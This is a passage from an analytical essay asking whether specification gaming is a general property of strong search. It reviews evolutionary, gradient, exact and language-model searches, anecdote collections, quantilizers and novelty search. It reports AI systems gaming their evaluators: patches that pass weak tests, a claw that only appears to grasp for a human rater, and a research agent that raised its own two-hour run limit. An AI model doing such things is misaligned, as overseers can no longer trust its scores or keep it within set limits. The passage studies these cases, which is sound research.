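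Part of that influence comes from which changes a method can make. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers together, which suits an exploit made of many small, coordinated changes, such as CycleGAN's hidden pattern. Random changes would be very unlikely to assemble one unless each part raised the score. But gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and none exists between a program that leaves the answer files alone and one that deletes them. A random edit can make that change in one step. A language model can too, and it can also use what it has learned about how tests work, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve did.

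Methods also differ in what they reward. Suppose a language model exploits a flaw in 1% of its answers, the exploit always passes, and 20% of its other answers pass. With 256 answers per step, GRPO would typically sample two or three exploits and reinforce each one. An evolution strategy instead scores a whole altered network by the average score across its answers. A copy that used the exploit twice as often would average only about 0.008 points more, while chance typically shifts an average over 256 answers by about 0.025. The strategy would have to combine many copies before the exploit stood out. This may partly explain why Qiu and colleagues saw nonsense answers with GRPO but not with their evolution strategy. Scoring whole networks would delay a rare exploit but gives little protection against one that is already common.

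Methods also differ in how consistently they game. Depending on the random seed, GenProg found either an exploit or a correct repair for the same median program. The exact method in the maze experiments always blocked the obstacle when it could. Running a randomized search several times can therefore reveal an exploit that a single run missed. Repeating a deterministic search gives the same answer, so checking it requires changing the model or the specification.

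## Whether the cases support a claim about every strong search

Searches as different as an evolutionary algorithm and an exact logical procedure have gamed their evaluators. Some writers infer from such cases that any strong search will do the same, including AI systems that nobody has built yet. The full argument has five steps:

1. Unrelated search methods have gamed their evaluators.
2. What these methods have in common is that they select on a score.
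3. Selecting on a score is therefore what causes gaming.
4. A stronger search finds more flaws.
5. Strong future systems will therefore game the evaluators that people write for them.

Different authors supply different steps. Dharna and colleagues cover the first three when they conclude that, because similar exploits recur, gaming is "not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". The fourth is close to Krakovna and colleagues' point that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) retells the cases of Thompson's tone discriminator and the evolved radio as a warning about more powerful searches. Dharna and colleagues also predict that approximations of safety goals "will almost certainly be vulnerable to reward hacking".

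Lehman and colleagues make the most sweeping suggestion, that evolutionary surprises "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems". But their suggestion is about surprises in general, and many of the ones they describe are not gaming.

### How the stories were collected

A few well-documented cases are enough to establish the first step, but not to show that gaming is common.

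Lehman and colleagues collected their anecdotes by sending a call to mailing lists on digital evolution, and they describe the 32 they chose as a "greatest hits" collection. Of the 27 headings that cover these anecdotes, only 11 are in the two categories about faulty scores and exploited bugs. The other 16 cover unexpected but valid solutions and resemblances to biology. Some cases among the 11 are also doubtful examples of gaming. In one, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open, and evolution found a way to hit a box so that the fingers were forced apart and ended up holding it. The researchers had not wanted this, but the robot did move the box.

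The collection by Dharna and colleagues contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented first-hand accounts. Like the earlier collection, it includes plain successes, such as Libratus, a program that beat leading poker players in 2017 with enormous bets that experts had avoided. The two collections are not independent samples. Dharna and colleagues present theirs as a sequel, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. The sequel's argument that different methods find similar exploits also relies partly on Sims's falling creatures and the elbow-walking robot, which the earlier collection had already described.

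Neither source counts the searches that went well. The 90 submissions that Lehman and colleagues received could come from 200 projects or from 20,000, which would imply very different rates of gaming. Some gaming also goes unreported, which would make the true rate higher than an estimate based on reported cases. Lehman and colleagues believe that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". They propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but it would have to separate gaming from pleasant surprises to be useful here.

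Studies that report all their runs are better evidence. Layzell's score was flawed, but half of his 20 runs still produced a real oscillator. Test code or weak tests let wrong patches through for about half of the 105 bugs in GenProg's benchmark. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported an outright bug in one of eight Atari games. Even if those games were a random sample, one in eight would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to just over 50%. None of these results fits a claim about "almost any" evaluator, although longer or stronger searches might have produced more exploits.

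### Other causes than selection

In every case, the search selected on a score, people had written the evaluator with ordinary candidates in mind, and the search could produce candidates they had not considered. If selection alone were enough to cause gaming, repairing the evaluator and running the same search again would make no difference.

Repairs usually make a difference. Lehman and colleagues' collection contains 16 stories of exploits, if each of the three program-repair projects counts as one. In nine of them, a repair apparently led to the behaviour the researchers wanted. After Krcah's repair, somersaulting towers replaced the motionless ones, and the account ends there. Punch's collaborators gave up after the second exploit, so nobody knows whether further repairs would have produced a realistic arrangement of carbon atoms. The other five stories mention no repair. The exploits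 are therefore caused by a flaw combined with a search that selects on the score, as the conditional claim already assumes.

Dharna and colleagues reply that retraining a system after each new exploit can't reliably stop it from exploiting unforeseen weaknesses. One of the papers they cite for this comes from Ofria's work with digital organisms. That example supports both sides, because Ofria's first repair failed to stop the organisms but his second, which dropped the separate test, succeeded.

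A repair also depends on someone noticing the exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained to grasp an object, using the judgements of a person watching on a screen. The claw moved between the camera and the object, so it only looked as if it was grasping. The person needed a second viewpoint to see this, and more video from the same camera would not have helped. By contrast, the researchers who watched the somersaults in Krcah's simulation or read GenProg's patches had information that the score did not include.

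Gaming can also appear without any visible competition between candidates. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, uses a language model to write and run machine-learning experiments. When one experiment exceeded the two-hour limit set for each run, the model raised the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. This edit did not come from a population of scripts competing on a score. The model's earlier training did involve scores, so selection may still be part of the cause, but the experiment cannot show that.

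Conversely, selection can have an unwanted result that no flaw in the scoring rule explains. In early genetic programming, the evolved programs kept growing until the search became very slow. Most of the added code did nothing, so it did not raise a program's score, but it protected the program's offspring because a random change was more likely to hit useless code. Suppose each copy receives one change at a random position. If half of a program's code is useless, at least half of its copies work as well as the original, and if 90% is useless, at least 90% do. Lehman and colleagues call this growth "bloat". Inspecting the scoring rule for exploits would not have revealed it, since the long programs scored no higher than short ones that did the same thing.

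Even if gaming has the same cause in every search method, it need not be equally common in each. Dharna and colleagues themselves call models trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to gaming. If that is right, the search method strongly affects how often gaming occurs in practice, even though no method is immune.

### What makes a search strong

A plausible mechanism supports the fourth step. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main AI system and a helper, a second system that trains or checks it. The essay argues that as the main system gains ability and computing power, it becomes more likely to exploit the helper, but that the likelihood also depends on how people use the helper. The risk is higher if the helper's output is the training signal, and lower if the main system is trained toward a goal largely independent of that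 output, as when the helper only inspects the finished system. A stronger search is therefore dangerous mainly when it selects on the flawed evaluator's output.

"Strong" also needs a reference point. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which compare searches over every possible scoring rule. Let f be a scoring rule on a finite set of candidates, and let d be the list of scores that a search has seen after m different candidates. For any two searches, a and b,

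Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over all possible rules f. Take three candidates that can each score 0 or 1, which allows eight rules. A search that tries two different candidates finds a 1 under six of the eight rules. This holds whichever candidate it tries first, and even if it uses the first result to choose the second candidate.

A search can therefore beat blind sampling on some scoring rules only by doing worse on others. It does well on problems that fit its assumptions, such as that similar candidates have similar scores. Real evaluators are far from a random draw of all possible rules, so the theorems do not imply that all searches are equally good in practice. They do mean that a search can be good at a task without being good at finding the evaluator's flaws. For instance, Prophet's model of human patches helped it reach correct patches before wrong ones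 that passed the same tests. A language model's knowledge of how test code works can instead lead it to the wrong patches first.

A stronger search may also find an intended solution that scores higher than the exploit. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 60, 1 in 1,000,000 is an intended solution that scores 100, and the rest score below 60. Blind sampling that keeps the top scorer then gives the following results.

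| Candidates tried | Winner is an exploit | Winner is an intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

In this example, gaming is a problem of medium-strength search. If the exploit scored 120 instead, testing more candidates would make it more certain to win. Both patterns occur in the recorded cases. In Minecraft, the network that was probably better at making basic items ignored the inventory glitch. The cache policy that kept every token, however, scored 11 points more than the best honest policy, so a longer search would not have displaced it.

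Some results that looked like gaming turned out to be sound. Babak Hodjat used an evolutionary algorithm to find rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one of several input signals. The winning set of rules seemed too small to do this correctly. His team suspected an exploit, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, every answer was right. The set could be smaller because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules.

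In 2014 Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual physics experiments at random from lasers, beam splitters and other lab equipment, computed the results, and added useful arrangements to its toolbox. He wanted complex entanglement, a quantum link between the properties of separate particles. He let the program use two crystals, each of which produced a pair of photons with three possible shared states. Krenn assumed that combining them could produce entanglement in at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later the program returned an arrangement with 10.

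Krenn's program exceeded the theoretical maximum because he had estimated that maximum incorrectly. A result like this usually suggests a bug in the simulator, as it did with Feldt's brakes, but after several days Krenn and his adviser Anton Zeilinger worked out that the physics was correct. In the program's arrangement, either crystal could have produced all the photons, and there was an extra possibility because which one did remained undetermined. This was similar to a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. The discovery led to predictions that several laboratories have since confirmed.

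If the evaluator matches the goal exactly, a stronger search can only improve the result. The developers of AlphaGo Zero wanted it to win at Go, and the rules of Go determine who has won. Over 40 days of training, the program rediscovered standard corner openings that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professional players now study.

### Does gaming belong to maximizing?

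In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner disputes an assumption that often accompanies the fifth step, that a system selected for high reward will come to pursue reward. He points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not organize their lives around doing so. Training a robot with a reward for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led to that behaviour, and these may concern rubbish and bins without involving the reward. Such a robot might understand that pressing its reward button would change its future behaviour, but have no reason to press it.

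Turner has since explained that the essay concerned a system's motives, although it is sometimes read as a denial of gaming. He agrees that present language models often find unintended ways to meet a specification. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block gamed its reward whether or not it represented that reward. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the training process, which changes a system according to its score, from the process by which the trained system chooses actions. If training stops when people start to use the system, only the second process continues. Turner's argument therefore affects predictions but not the historical cases, because a system that gamed one evaluator during training will not necessarily look for flaws in the next.

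People disagree about how far the argument extends. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits it to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system directly according to the rewards its actions earn, without a model of the world. He also accepts that value iteration, which works backwards from rewards through a table of situations, can force a system towards the highest reward anywhere in the table. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer known as Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The post includes a request for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are.

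In later essays that bear more directly on search, Turner blames gaming on a design in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the system looks for the highest-graded plan among all possible plans. Such a system searches for inputs that fool its own grader. Turner contrasts a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. Only the second child gains from misleading her. Turner thinks intelligent systems can work like the first child, using their judgement to choose between a few plans without searching all possible plans for the one they would rate highest.

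Critics have raised two main objections. One is that a short list of plans is only as safe as the process that produced it. If a generator proposes an exploit once in 100,000 plans, the best of three plans will almost never be an exploit. But if earlier training on the same score has raised that rate to one in ten, there is a 27% chance that the three plans include one. The selection for exploits then happens when the generator is trained, not when a plan is chosen. The other objection is that a developer who searches harder may get better results and displace one who doesn't. Turner answers that maximizing over all plans is wasteful, because the system has to defend its grader against options it generates itself.

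The older cases support part of Turner's diagnosis. Sims's creatures, Thompson's circuits and the checkerboard all came from searches that kept whatever scored highest. But a search can go wrong without an enormous number of options. Kali tried fewer than 1,700 patches per bug, in a fixed order, and most of the patches it returned were wrong. Turner's alternative is also unavailable for many searches. A circuit or a lens has no motives for a designer to direct toward the real goal, so a search for one has to rely on an external test.

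### Searches that select less hard

A different response is to keep the score but limit how hard the search selects on it. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which works as follows:

1. Choose a source of ordinary candidates, such as plans that people would write.
2. Rank its candidates by score.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction q.

This procedure can multiply a candidate's probability by at most 1/q. If exploits make up a fraction p of the ordinary candidates, the chance of picking one is at most

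p/q

With p at 1 in 100,000 and q at 1%, that is 1 in 1,000. A search that keeps the best of a million draws from the same source finds an exploit almost every time. In the earlier model with normally distributed value and error, and a rare flaw worth 10 points, the expected true value was about 1.1 for the best of a million candidates and about 1.9 for a random pick from the top 1%.

The quantilizer's bound depends on how often its source of candidates produces bad ones. Most patches that pass a weak test suite are wrong, and all passing patches get the same top score, so picking among them at random gives no protection. A quantilizer also gives up the rarest good solutions along with the exploits, and its risk accumulates with use. If each pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit in 1,000 independent picks is about 63%.

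Novelty search, which Kenneth Stanley devised after his accidental car, drops the score for the task altogether. It measures what each candidate does, for example where a robot ends up, and compares this with what earlier candidates did. One common measure of novelty is the average distance to the k most similar earlier results:

novelty = (1/k) × Σ distance(new result, similar result)

Candidates with high novelty become parents. A fall that was novel at first scores lower as similar falls accumulate, so selection does not keep favoring it.

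Lehman and colleagues mention one result in favour of search that does not concentrate on short-term gains in fitness. When researchers let evolution adjust its own mutation rate, selection for fitness turned mutations off, because most of them do harm in the short run, and this stopped further progress. The problem disappeared in a search of the other kind.

Novelty search still selects on a number, which can have flaws of its own. If a sensor adds random noise to the recorded result, a useless candidate may look new every time. The search will also collect exploits of the simulator, since a creature that flies off because of a collision bug is novel, but it does not discard everything else in their favour. Anyone who then wants a good walker has to choose one from the collection, and choosing by a flawed score brings back the original problem.

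### Consequences for the two claims

The objections affect the conditional and broad claims differently. The conditional claim assumes that the evaluator has a flaw the search can reach, and that exploiting it scores higher than doing the task as intended. The broad claim is that strong searches will game almost any evaluator.

| Objection | Conditional claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| The collections leave out searches that went well | Unaffected, because it says nothing about frequency | Loses its main support |
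| Repairs often work | Consistent, because a repair removes the flaw | Fails for repaired evaluators, unless the search finds another flaw |
| Strength depends on the class of problems | Unaffected once someone specifies which flaws the search can reach | Too vague until someone specifies the class |
| A stronger search may reach the intended solution | Consistent if that solution scores more than the exploit | Fails where the intended solution is reachable and scores most |
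| A system need not maximize a grade | Does not apply to a system that doesn't select hard on a score | Does not cover such systems, if people can build capable ones |
| A search can select less hard | Consistent, because the claim requires hard selection | Holds only for searches that maximize, or where exploits are common among ordinary candidates |

A defender of the broad claim can narrow it to tasks for which nobody can write an exact test. Dharna and colleagues come close to this when they draw on Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues that any fixed objective is misleading for a hard enough task. The narrower claim would leave out Go and the cap sets, and the successful repairs of simple evaluators would count less against it. But it would still be a claim about how often gaming occurs, and the older experiments offer little evidence for it because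 most involved tasks that an expert could check by watching the winner or reading its code.
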